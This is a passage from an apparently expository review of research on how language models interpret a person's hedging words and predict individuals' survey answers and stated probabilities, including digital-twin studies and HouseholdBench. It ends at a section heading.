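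Some leaning of this kind is reasonable. Most adults know plenty of easy trivia, so the speaker probably gives a true and familiar statement fairly high credence, and a reader who hears only "possible" may suspect her of understating it. Belem and colleagues interpret the gap as models confusing their own belief with the speaker's, but their design can't fully separate that confusion from a sensible guess about what speakers tend to know. However, people who read the same sentences could make the same guess, and their answers moved much less, so most of the models' gap looks like error.

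A model of one person is justified in leaning on its own opinion only as far as she has the same information as the model, as in the version of the principle of charity that Lewis preferred. When she is mistaken, her words are the best evidence of the mistake, and a model that discounts them in favor of its own opinion will miss it.

The same leakage affects what models write. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought something "probable". When the claim was that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that the scientists "conclude" it. When the claim was that early vaccination raises the chance of autism, it wrote that the study "suggests" a "possible link". Most of us would want the second headline to be cautious, but the same habit could introduce errors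 if one model condensed Ana's interview into notes and another estimated her credences from them. If the first model assigns a low probability to something Ana called "probable", the notes may use "possible" instead, and the second model can't recover her original word from them.

### What newer models do

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 words and phrases. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. On average, the models put the words in the same order as people did and gave almost exactly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the words in between, the models' numbers were generally higher than people's.

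The largest discrepancy was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at about 37% on average. Few people mean 37%, because some take the word to mean a chance close to zero and others a chance close to 50%. Neither average is a good guide to what an individual means, so a model needs to find out which meaning its principal intends.

The models' numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" are also closer to mirror images than people's are. Exact mirror images would add up to 100. The models' averages add up to about 96, and people's add up to only 85. Asking the models to explain their answers generally made each model more consistent across attempts, but it didn't remove the upward shift.

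Petridis and colleagues also checked whether models are consistent with themselves. They gave each model a number, asked for a phrase to describe it, and then asked separately what number that phrase meant. Even the best model, GPT-5.5, gave an answer that differed from the original number by 4.5 points on average. Four of the smaller models did worse than the 25 points they would have averaged by answering 50 every time. These errors are another reason to avoid having a model paraphrase Ana's hedges before anyone estimates her credences.

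This study can't show whether newer models still let their own beliefs affect their answers, because the prompts contained only the words, with no speaker and no statement. A different kind of test suggests that some newer models have improved. In a paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Nutchanon Yongsatianchot gave models a story in which a girl puts something in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister then moves it to another container and rearranges all the containers. The model has to give the probability that the girl will look first in each container.

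People who know where the object really is tend to give that place too high a probability, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 gave the blue container close to 100% whether or not it was told the true location. The older GPT-4o was less reliable. So at least one newer model can keep the true location from affecting its answer when a story makes the character's belief plain. Ana's "likely" is much more open to interpretation, and GPT-5's own opinion could still affect the number it assigns.

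The instruction not to fact-check helped the models that Nguyen and Salim tested, and it is worth adding to any prompt that asks what Ana thinks. A stronger precaution is to hide the claim, so the model reads only "Ana says that X is likely" and has nothing to form an opinion about. But this also hides whether X is a late delivery or a collapsed roof, which legitimately affects what she means by "likely". Asking the question with and without the claim would at least show how much the claim changes the estimate.

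### Politeness, audience and irony

People talk differently to different listeners, but the table of how often Ana says "likely" assumed that she talks the same way to everyone. People hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status, such as a manager or a teacher, according to the research that Ulmer and colleagues review. They also hedge to soften criticism or to avoid blame for being wrong, and they overstate their confidence when they want to persuade. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes that their choice of words also depends on whether the other side is being cooperative.

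Ana might tell a nervous client that there "could be a small delay" and tell her foreman the same afternoon that "there's no way we make June", even though her credence hasn't changed. A model that learned her habits from emails to clients would mistake the message to the foreman for a sudden change of mind. If it had only the client emails, it would underestimate how often she expects trouble. Andreadis and colleagues cite a study in which polite speakers communicated lower risks than less polite ones, which is consistent with that underestimate. The remedy is to estimate separate rates for each audience, but her record is already small, and this leaves less data for each estimate.

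Facts about the speaker can also change a model's reading when they shouldn't. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people on some English probability words but not others, and also found divergences when the prompts used gendered roles or Chinese contexts. Men and women may well hedge differently on average, but Ana's emails are better evidence of how she hedges than her gender is.

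Human listeners make a related adjustment for speakers who seem less fluent. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment where people heard odd sentences such as "the mother gave the candle the daughter". When the speaker had a strong foreign accent, listeners more often decided that she meant "to the daughter". They trusted her words less and relied more on their own expectations. This is sensible when those expectations are reliable, as they are here. But a model that did the same with a principal's second-language English would rely most on its own expectations for the people whose views it is least likely to predict correctly.

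Irony is harder still, because the intended meaning can be the opposite of the literal one. Suppose Ana writes "Oh, the council will *definitely* approve that by Friday," and her credence is either 0.95 or 0.05. If it is 0.95, she would write this sincerely half the time. If it is 0.05, she would write it as a joke a fifth of the time. If the reader starts out thinking the two credences equally probable, the estimate is 0.69. If the reader knows what Ana thinks of the council and so starts out nine to one in favor of 0.05, the estimate is 0.25.

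How the reader interprets Ana's joke now depends almost entirely on what the reader believed about her beforehand. A model that doesn't know what she thinks of the council, and relies on its own view of how councils work, may take the joke literally. People usually recognize sarcasm because they know the speaker would find the literal claim ridiculous, and finding it ridiculous themselves isn't enough.

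### What the voice adds

If Ana had said all this on the phone, her voice would have given the client more evidence of how sure she was. According to the research summarized in *From Delays to Densities* (2024), confident speakers tend to talk faster and louder, with fewer and shorter pauses, and to let their pitch fall at the end, while unsure speakers tend to let it rise.

Listeners use a speaker's pitch and facial expression when they turn words into numbers. For *Raising Eyebrows and Raising Pitch*, Spapens, Vromans and colleagues filmed a Dutch speaker using 28 phrases, such as "likely" and "almost certain", to describe a plan's chance of success. He said each phrase with rising and with falling pitch, and with a neutral face and a doubtful one. The 100 participants rated how certain he seemed from 1 to 7 and gave the probability that the plan would succeed. Rising pitch lowered his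 apparent certainty by about 1.5 points, and a doubtful face by about 1.8.

Rising pitch and a doubtful face also made the probabilities less extreme, so a doubtful "almost never" came out higher and a doubtful "almost always" came out lower. A model therefore can't lower every estimate when a speaker sounds hesitant, and it may be better to record the hesitation as a wider range. Participants also disagreed more about the numbers when either cue was present, so the cues showed that the speaker was unsure but didn't settle what his credence was.

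Those were performances, but *Cognitive and metacognitive markers of memory retrieval performance in speech prosody* (Wilschut, Sense and van Rijn, 2026) tested whether real doubt is audible. Forty students learning Lithuanian vocabulary spoke each translation aloud and then moved a slider to show how confident they were in it. Pitch and speed of speech mainly tracked their confidence, while loudness tracked whether the answer was right.

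This result is encouraging because it suggests that what a person believes and whether she is right affect her voice differently. A system that relied on the wrong vocal cues would predict her accuracy instead of her belief. But the students were recalling single words in a quiet lab, and being sure of a translation is different from putting the chance of a late job at 20%.

A hesitation can signal doubt or just a search for a word. In one experiment, reported by Discover Magazine, listeners who heard a typical speaker say "uh" looked toward the less common of the objects in front of them, such as an igloo, because they expected her to be searching for an unusual word. When a speaker hesitated before common words instead, listeners learned the pattern and began to look toward the common objects. So Ana's pauses, like her vocabulary, need to be compared with her own habits. The same is true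 of her intonation, since some people often end sentences on a rise.

Listeners may also hear doubt as dishonesty. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) found in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* that people judge a speaker's certainty and honesty from a common pattern in the voice. A system that learned from listeners' judgments could therefore mistake an honest "I'm not sure" for an attempt to mislead.

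These experiments, which measured human listeners or the sound itself, show that a recording contains information about the speaker's confidence. They did not test whether a language model that accepts audio will use that information when someone asks it for a credence. Wilschut and colleagues think software could infer a speaker's confidence in real time without asking her, at least in a language-learning program.

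A model that receives only a transcript can't use the speaker's tone of voice. If Ana pauses for three seconds, grimaces and says "Yeah, likely?", a tidy transcript reads "Yeah, likely." Keeping the pauses, fillers and question mark would preserve some of what she conveyed. An interviewer who heard the pause could do better by asking her right then for a number or a range.

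## How well do models predict the answers of particular people?

Most of what a client might want to know about Ana's views isn't in her emails. For example, she has never mentioned whether she expects house prices to fall next year. To predict her answer, a model has to start from what people like her usually think and adjust for whatever else it knows about her.

### Inferring one view from another

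Suppose builders' credences that prices will fall average 0.3. Ana has written that she puts the chance of higher interest rates at 0.8, while other builders average 0.5. Builders who expect higher rates also tend to expect lower prices, and the two credences have a correlation of 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If builders' credences vary equally widely on both questions, the best straight-line estimate of her view on prices is

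typical view on prices + correlation × (her view on rates − typical view on rates) = 0.3 + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.42

Ana's answer on interest rates is 0.3 above the typical builder's, but her estimated answer on prices is only 0.12 above. Statisticians call this pull toward the typical view *shrinkage*, and it gets stronger as the evidence about the person gets weaker.

Knowing one of a person's beliefs leaves much uncertainty about the others. Even with a correlation of 0.4, builders' real credences would spread around estimates based on one other belief 92% as widely as around the plain average. Most survey answers are much more weakly correlated. Among the 1,052 Americans in Park, Zou and colleagues' *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), the average correlation between two answers, ignoring its direction, was 0.12. At that strength,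 one answer reveals almost nothing about another, so a model needs either many clues or a few very informative ones.

A language model can learn from its training text which opinions tend to go together. *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Studdiford and colleagues, 2024) tested how much one informative answer helps a model predict a person's other answers. It used a survey in which 564 Americans had rated 64 claims on a six-step scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true", a coarse measure of credence. The survey revealed groups of claims whose ratings were correlated across respondents, including one group of 12 supernatural claims and another of 6 partisan ones. The researchers gave ChatGPT a respondent's demographics and her rating of one claim, then asked it for her ratings of the others.

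On a scale from −3 to 3, the twins given only demographics missed people's answers about the supernatural by 2.54 on average. Adding the person's view on whether anyone can talk to the dead cut the error to 1.29, but adding their view on gun control cut it only to 2.31. So the model was using the content of the added belief, and its predictions roughly reflected which other beliefs that one was related to.

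For the partisan claims, the person's view on gun control reduced the error only from 1.32 to 1.25. The survey's background data included political leaning, so the model probably already had most of the information that an opinion on gun control could add. Chuang and colleagues also chose the claim most strongly tied to each group of claims, and a belief picked at random from someone's emails would help less. The model they used, from early 2024, couldn't reliably copy an answer either, and was off by more than 0.3 on average even when the prompt included the answer it had to give.

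### Who someone is and what else she thinks

*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of clue on a much wider range of topics. It used data from 5,775 users of a debate website who had sided for or against propositions about religion, politics, sports and the relative value of bishops and knights in chess. The researchers gave nine small models a user's demographics, the oldest 80% of the user's stances, both or neither, and had the models predict the user's newest stances. They removed earlier stances that were too similar to those being predicted.

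The scoring gives "agree" and "disagree" equal weight, so guessing gets about 50. With no information about the user, the models averaged 50.5. Demographics raised this to 56.0, earlier stances to 56.5, and both together to 57.8. The best model reached 63.5.

The averages combine topics with different results. Demographics helped more than earlier stances in predicting answers about politics, religion and society, while earlier stances helped more with sports, entertainment, cars and travel. In some categories, models did worse with both kinds of information than with one. The "demographics" also included each user's political and religious ideology, which are themselves beliefs. Without them, the comparison would probably have favored earlier stances more clearly.

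These scores are low partly because a person's views are hard to predict from a short profile, even for humans. In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024), which used data from the same website, language models predicted users' stances from demographics and basic beliefs about as well as human judges did. Even a correctly predicted stance doesn't show the user's credence, because a user who thinks a proposition 55% likely and one who is certain of it may both click "agree".

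### A two-hour interview with each of 1,052 people

Park and colleagues gave a model much more information about each person. In 2024, an AI interviewed each participant for about two hours on their life, work, family and views on society. The participants then filled in the General Social Survey (a long-running questionnaire about Americans' attitudes and circumstances), took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

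In the study's latest revision (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 read one person's record at a time and predicted that person's answers to 150 of the survey questions. Park and colleagues removed each target question from the record and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. Participants had still volunteered the answer outright for about one question in ten, and for about four in ten they had said something from which the model could infer it. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

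| How the answer was predicted | Answers matched exactly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Everyone's commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Model fine-tuned on interviews and surveys | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing people's demographics, including party and ideology, made the model only about one point more accurate than always choosing the most common answer. Having both the interview and the survey closed two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency. Researchers often report the model's accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. That ratio would be 92% here, which can make the model seem nearly perfect even though always choosing the most common answer would score 75%.

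The fine-tuned model was Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' records and their answers to the same questions. When they trained it with demographics alone, it reached only 62.2%, so most of the improvement came from the interviews and surveys. But this method works only if hundreds of other people have already answered the question, so it can't help with a question that only Ana's client has asked.

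The last row of the table is the *test-retest agreement*, which researchers use as a practical ceiling because people don't always give the same answer twice. A model can still exceed it. If Ana answers "agree" to a question 80% of the time and "disagree" the other 20%, two of her answers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts "agree" will be right 80% of the time. Test-retest agreement can also overstate how consistent people are, because they may remember what they said two weeks earlier and repeat it. Park and colleagues suspect this happened in their study, because their participants were more consistent on 108 of 131 questions than earlier research on the same survey suggested they would be.

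The overall figure also mixes beliefs with facts about people's lives. A twin can correctly infer that someone rents her home without capturing what she believes. On 35 questions about facts and behavior, accuracy was 65% with demographics and 81% with the interview and survey, close to the participants' own 85%. On 67 questions about political attitudes and voting, it rose from 62% to 71%, compared with 78% for the participants.

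### Does the twin resemble the person or a type?

A model could match 72.8% of answers and still give a generic American's answers most of the time. To check this, Park and colleagues asked the same model the survey questions without any personal information, then compared these generic answers with those of 200 participants and their twins. The demographic twins matched the generic answers 75% of the time and their own person's answers only 61% of the time. The twins with interviews and surveys matched the generic answers 64% of the time and their own person's answers 73% of the time. When one of these fuller twins gave a different answer from the generic one, it matched the person in 67% of cases, while the generic answer would have matched in at most 25%.

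The twins' answers were still too strongly correlated with each other. The average correlation between two answers was 0.12 among the participants, 0.36 among the demographic twins and 0.21 among the fuller ones. The twins' attitudes also followed political ideology more closely than people's did. If Ana is conservative about taxes and liberal about drugs, a model that overestimates how strongly such views go together will tend to predict that she is conservative about both or liberal about both.

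Some of this excess comes from prediction itself. A good prediction leaves out the quirks nobody could have foreseen, so predicted answers look more orderly than real ones. Park and colleagues measured this effect with gradient-boosted decision trees, an ordinary statistical method that learns simple rules from other people's answers without a language model. The correlations in its predictions were 1.45 times as strong as those in people's answers, compared with 1.74 times for the fuller twins. So most of the excess would probably appear with any good predictor, and the language model added the rest.

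A model can predict a person's answers almost as well from part of an interview, or a summary of it, as from the full transcript. Keeping only a random fifth of each transcript lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 67.1%, and replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it to 68.7%. This is encouraging for people like Ana, whose record is short, although her emails to clients cover much less of her life than even a fifth of one of those interviews.

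However, richer records didn't help the model predict what people did with money. In the economic games, where participants decided how much to share or to trust someone with, the demographic twins were off by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the fuller twins by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while the participants came within 0.21 of their own earlier choices. People's reports about themselves helped the model predict their other reports much more than they helped it predict their actions. The games tested generosity and trust rather than betting, but anyone who plans to let a twin spend her money has reason to test it on her choices as well as her answers.

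Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, which sells simulations of this kind. A fourth holds equity in it, and a fifth co-founded a similar company. They say they designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before either company existed.

### What the model's own percentages refer to

Park and colleagues also had the model state a probability for each possible answer, for 200 of the participants. They scored these probabilities with the Brier score and compared the result with a simple reference, which always forecasts each answer at the rate at which the whole sample gave it. The comparison uses a *skill score*:

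skill score = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ reference's Brier score)

A skill score of 0 means the model did no better than the reference, and 1 would mean it predicted every answer correctly and with certainty. The score was 0.03 with demographics, 0.21 with the interview, and 0.28 with the interview and survey, a 28% lower penalty than the reference's.

These probabilities describe the model's uncertainty about participants' answers, and reporting them as the participants' credences would be a mistake, however well the model scores. Suppose a survey asks Ana, "Will house prices fall next year?" and the model gives a 70% probability that she will answer yes. Ana may be certain that prices will fall, in which case her credence is close to 1 and the model just has too little information about her to predict her answer with confidence. Or the model may give a 99% probability that she will answer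 no, and be right, when her credence that prices will fall is 0.45.

The probabilities were well calibrated, so they are still useful for deciding when to trust a prediction. The demographic twins were slightly better calibrated than the others, even though they added almost no information beyond the sample's overall answers. They resemble Dawid's forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day.

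### New questions for 500-question twins

Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*. They built digital twins from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. Over half of the questions measure personality, and the rest cover demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, classic experiments on bias and how people respond to prices.

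The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes in all, such as how willing they were to share a particular article or how they felt about algorithms that screen job applicants. Twins running on GPT-4.1 answered the same questions. The accuracy measure gives partial credit for answers that are close, as Kinzinger and Hartmann's scoring does.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
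|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The same prompt for everyone | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 higher than random answers score (0.629). Giving the model more than 500 of each person's answers raised accuracy by only 0.014 over using the same prompt for everyone, and the difference between giving it full records and giving it demographics could be due to chance. There was room to improve, since an earlier version of the paper, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), cites a test-retest accuracy of 0.817 for the same panel, though on different questions.

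The correlation improved more than the accuracy did. The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers to a question have twins who also give higher answers, and it can rise without any twin getting closer to its person. Suppose Ana's credence in something is 0.2 and her colleague Ben's is 0.4. A model that answers 0.3 for both is off by 0.1 each time. If a fuller record leads it to answer 0.3 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben, it gets their order and the gap between them right but is still off by 0.1 each time.

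The second model is better for a company that wants to know which customers are keenest, but the two are equally wrong about Ana's credence. The second model's error would be easier to fix, because asking either person one question would reveal that its predictions are 0.1 too high. An average correlation of 0.197 is far from that ideal case.

### Five ways the twins were wrong

Peng and colleagues also described five distortions. They preregistered the 19 studies but not this part of the analysis, so it is more exploratory.

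Even with 500 answers from each person, the twins stayed too close to the model's default answers. On average, their answers differed from those defaults by 0.175 of the scale and from the real people's answers by 0.252. They also varied less from one another than people's answers do on 154 of the 164 outcomes, a pattern called *variance compression*. When the twins did move away from the defaults, they moved toward a demographic stereotype, and their answers differed by just 0.132 from those of twins given only demographics.

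Twins also matched people better if they had more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Because a model does worse on people with less common views, its average accuracy can be a poor guide to its accuracy for any one principal.

The last two distortions concern the beliefs expressed in the twins' answers. The first is an ideological slant toward technology and toward trusting other people. The twins were more likely than their humans to answer that people are fair, and their answers showed more comfort with hiring by algorithm. The second is that their answers were too rational and too well informed. The twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly where real participants made mistakes, which is the same error as answering 0.4 for Ana because 40% of building jobs really do finish late.

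In one exception, the twins showed a strong bias toward default options in a famous published experiment but not in an unpublished one on the same bias. They had probably learned the published result and were reproducing it instead of predicting what these particular people would do.

### Why the two tests seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Park and colleagues counted exact matches on the survey, while Peng and colleagues gave credit for near misses, so 72.8% and 0.748 are not comparable. Comparing the correlations can also mislead. As Peng and colleagues point out, Park and colleagues calculated correlations across questions for each person in the earlier version of their study. That is a much easier test, because a model can do well just by predicting which questions everyone scores highly on. A twin based only on the fact that most people think rain is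 likelier than an earthquake would already have some correlation with Ana across those two questions, without any information about her.

But better measures don't eliminate the gap. On survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues now also report a correlation of 0.64 between the twins' answers and the participants', compared with 0.76 between the participants' original answers and their own retest. This statistic estimates the correlation between the opinions behind people's coarse answers, so it is usually higher than an ordinary correlation, but not by enough to explain the difference between 0.2 and 0.64.

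The choice of model doesn't seem to explain much either. Park and colleagues' first version reached 85% of the participants' own consistency with GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-4.1 and far older than Claude Opus 5.5. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5, as well as one fine-tuned on their panel. Their best average correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

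The most convincing explanation is that the two studies used different questions and records. Both teams ran gradient-boosted decision trees on their data, which allows a comparison that doesn't depend on a language model. On Park and colleagues' survey questions, the trees reached 72.6%, almost the same as the twins. On the Columbia outcomes, they never reached a correlation of 0.29, even after training on 650 other people's answers to the question they were predicting. Park and colleagues' survey answers were therefore much easier to predict from the rest of a person's record than the Columbia outcomes were.

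This makes sense given what was in the records. In Park and colleagues' study, a model predicting someone's opinion on one social issue was given her opinions on dozens of others, or two hours of conversation about her life. In the Columbia study, it had to predict a person's reaction to a specific article or job advertisement from her personality scores and her answers to puzzles. The General Social Survey is also old and widely discussed, so a language model may have learned its typical patterns of answers in training, whereas many of the Columbia questions were new. But the trees weren't trained on text, and they also did well on one set of questions and badly on the other, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

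The language model did contribute information of its own on the new questions, since the twins predicted answers without seeing anyone's answers to those questions. The trees needed about 180 people's answers to each question to match the twins' correlation, but only about 75 to match their accuracy.

The two studies even disagree about political moderates, whom the Columbia twins matched best and Park and colleagues' interview twins matched worst. This may be because the studies used different measures. Giving credit for near misses helps people who answer near the middle of a scale, since their twins' answers can never be very far from their own, but counting only exact matches removes that advantage. Park and colleagues also found that moderates were among the least consistent with their own answers two weeks later.

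In both studies, telling the model a person's demographics, such as age, sex and party, improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over predicting the same answer for everyone. A model told only that Ana is a builder of a certain age and politics should therefore be treated as if it had been told nothing about her. A fuller record will help mainly with questions close to the topics it covers.

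### Twins from existing household surveys

Few people will sit through a two-hour interview to create a twin, but many have already answered long surveys. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed households since 1984. Each twin could draw on up to 766 of the person's earlier answers, and they tested it on 183 others. They used three models small enough to run on one graphics processor, because the panel's license prohibits sending its data to a commercial provider.

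The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.590. One model scored about 65% with an empty personal record and 76.2% with the full one. That gain of 10.8 points compares with 1.4 for the Columbia twins.

Only 7 of the 183 test questions were about attitudes, values or personality, so this result supports the optimists less than it appears to. Most asked about matters like work, housing, income and migration, where one fact often determines another. The study shows that models can fill gaps in a person's record, which is useful to a company with an incomplete customer database, but it hardly tests whether models can infer what that person thinks.

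Its comparison of methods is still relevant to Ana. When they had the full record, all three models did better with the person's original questions and answers than with a written summary of them. The difference ranged from 0.3 to 9.8 points across the models. The number of answers in the record mattered more than which answers were included. Choosing the questions on which people differ most did no better than choosing the same number at random.

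*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) focused more on people's own judgments. It used data on respondents in France, Germany and Spain from a European survey of people over 50. A small model received either seven demographic facts about a person or about 175 of their answers, and predicted their answers to 15 questions on subjects such as health, memory, finances and satisfaction with life. Most of the team work for the insurer AXA, which has an interest in how people plan for retirement.

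Predictions of individuals were better with the fuller record on 14 of the 15 questions and equally good on the other. For life satisfaction, the correlation with people's real answers rose from 0.31 to 0.49. A conventional statistical model, which had the advantage of training on other respondents' answers to the same question, did better still on 11 of the 15. The researchers removed only the target question from each record, so some answers may have been easy to infer from closely related questions.

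The paper instead emphasizes that the fuller twins reduced the average total variation distance from 0.422 to 0.280. That distance is measured between whole groups, so it can't show whether any particular twin resembled its person.

The study also clearly shows that a model can mispredict people by answering too accurately. One question asked how much €2,000 would grow to after two years at 10% interest. Nearly all the twins given only demographics gave the correct answer, €2,420, while many real respondents got it wrong. The fuller record made the twins' answers more like people's, but they were still right too often. Two other questions asked respondents for the percent chance that they would live to a certain age and that they would work full-time after 63. Those answers are much closer to credences than a rating or a yes is.

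## How well do models predict the probabilities that people report?

A few surveys ask people directly for their probabilities. Since 2013, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has run a monthly internet panel, the Survey of Consumer Expectations. About 1,200 to 1,300 heads of household say how likely they are to lose their job or move, and how likely prices are to rise by various amounts. Most participants stay in the panel for up to a year, so researchers can give a model someone's earlier answers and test how closely it predicts the next one.

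### Predicting this month's answer

Huang and colleagues used this panel for the five probability tasks in HouseholdBench, which has 32 tasks from six American surveys. The other 27 ask for amounts, such as household spending, or for categories, such as employment status. The probability tasks cover:

- workers' chances of losing their job within a year, of quitting it, and of finding another within three months if they lost it
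- jobseekers' chances of finding acceptable work within 3 months and within 12
- the chance of moving home within a year
- the chance that someone with a mortgage will move within three years if they can take their current interest rate with them
- inflation over two different years, with 100 percentage points to divide among ten ranges, and the chances that unemployment, savings rates and share prices will be higher in a year.

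The prompt addresses the model as the respondent. It gives the person's age, education, region and income bracket, and describes their finances and how the national economy has done recently. It also includes their answers to the same questions a month earlier. (In the mortgage task, it gives the ordinary chance of moving that they reported in the same interview.) For example, one 58-year-old had put the chance of moving to a new home at 30% in the previous interview. The model had to predict the new answer, which was zero.

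People's probabilities can change a lot in a month. A 66-year-old college graduate in the Northeast gave these two sets of answers about inflation over the next year:

| Inflation over the next year | Last month | This month | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% or more | 10% | 0% | 10 |
| 8% to 12% | 15% | 0% | 15 |
| 4% to 8% | 25% | 75% | 50 |
| 2% to 4% | 50% | 20% | 30 |
| 0% to 2% | 0% | 5% | 5 |

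The differences add up to 110 percentage points, so the total variation distance is half that, or 0.55. A model that repeated last month's answer would put 55% of this person's probability on the wrong outcomes.

Huang and colleagues tested 13 language models on at most 200 cases per task in each test set. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol all reached the best average distance, 0.139, which on a yes-or-no question means missing the person's answer by about 14 percentage points. Gradient-boosted trees, trained separately for each task on other people's answers, scored 0.141, a difference smaller than the sampling error of about 0.005. Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, scored 0.148, and the smallest model scored 0.229.

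None of them beat the no-change baseline, which ignores everything in the prompt except the person's earlier answer.

### Why the last answer is hard to beat

In the four tasks that gave the models each person's answer from the previous month, 26.9% of the new answers were exactly the same. Huang and colleagues attribute the models' failure to underestimating how often people repeat their answers. Their predictions departed from the previous answer too often.

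An appendix separates the reports that changed from those that didn't. On changed reports, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came closer than the baseline. But on unchanged reports the baseline is exactly right, so any adjustment a model makes adds error, and this error outweighed the two models' gains. If a model's answers are off by an average of 0.05 on the 27% of reports that stay the same, it has to beat the baseline by an average of about 0.018 on the rest to match it overall.

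Scoring by absolute error makes it hard to do better than predicting that a person will repeat their previous answer. On a yes-or-no question, the prediction with the lowest expected absolute error is the median of the probabilities the person might report. Suppose Ana said 25% last month, and there is a 27% chance that she will repeat it, a 45% chance that she will go lower and a 28% chance that she will go higher. Although she is more likely to go lower than higher, a prediction of 22% has a larger expected error than 25%, because the chance that she will go below 25% is less than half. When 27% of people repeat their answers, predicting a change reduces the average error only if more than about two-thirds of those who change their answers move in the same direction.

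The models may have learned something about how people's probabilities change even though they lost to the baseline, but their gains on changed reports are weak evidence of insight into individuals. If someone said 90% last month and gives a different answer now, the new answer is probably lower, because there is more room below 90% than above it. A model could therefore gain on changed reports just by predicting that extreme answers will move toward the middle.

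Giving the same answer twice also doesn't necessarily mean that a person's belief stayed the same. If Ana rounds to the nearest ten, her credence can fall from 0.23 to 0.17 while she says 20% both times. People who answer the same questions every month may also remember their earlier answers and repeat them. One 40-year-old with a low numeracy score gave 50%, 49% and 49% for the three questions about work, and a month later gave 50%, 51% and 50%. These could be steady beliefs, but they look more like someone saying "fifty-fifty" to mean "no idea". A model that copied them would get a nearly perfect score in either case.

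A model can also be right about a person's credence but wrong about what she reports. If Ana's credence stays at 25% but she says 20% one month and 30% the next, a model that answers 25% matches her credence exactly and misses each report by 5 percentage points. Because the panel's interviews are only monthly, we can't use them to distinguish a real change of mind from this kind of variation in reporting.

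The result is still useful for anyone building a twin. If the person gave a probability last month, the twin should keep that number unless there is a specific reason to change it. But HouseholdBench always supplies an earlier probability, and Ana's client wants to know about things she has never put a probability on. The no-change baseline can't make a prediction in those cases.

### Training on other people's answers

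If the models adjusted too much, training them on how real people's answers develop might correct this. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on 100,702 examples from 18 of the tasks, including four of the five probability tasks. They excluded the mortgage task from the training data to test whether any improvement would carry over to it.

They also tried a second kind of training. Ordinary fine-tuning treats the digits of a number as unrelated symbols, so when the right answer is 0.3, an answer of 0.4 counts as no better than 0.9. A "number-token loss" adds a penalty that grows with the distance from the right number. These are the resulting total variation distances:

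| Model | Four tasks used in training | Mortgage task, not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with number-token loss | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Same, averaging 16 answers | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with number-token loss | 0.15 | 0.13 |
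| Same, averaging 16 answers | 0.14 | 0.13 |

A very small model matched the best commercial ones on the tasks it was trained on. On the mortgage task, ordinary fine-tuning made both models worse, and using the number-token loss only brought them roughly back to their original performance. The mortgage results come from at most 200 people, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that training on some probability questions helps with a new one, which a twin would need.

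Decision trees, commercial models and fine-tuned small models were all about equally far from people's answers. Averaging two answers from Fable 5.1 didn't improve its score, so random variation between its answers isn't what limits its accuracy. The most likely explanation is that the records and people's own inconsistency now limit accuracy more than the models' ability does. If so, a more capable model given the same records won't get much closer.

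### Predictions over a longer gap

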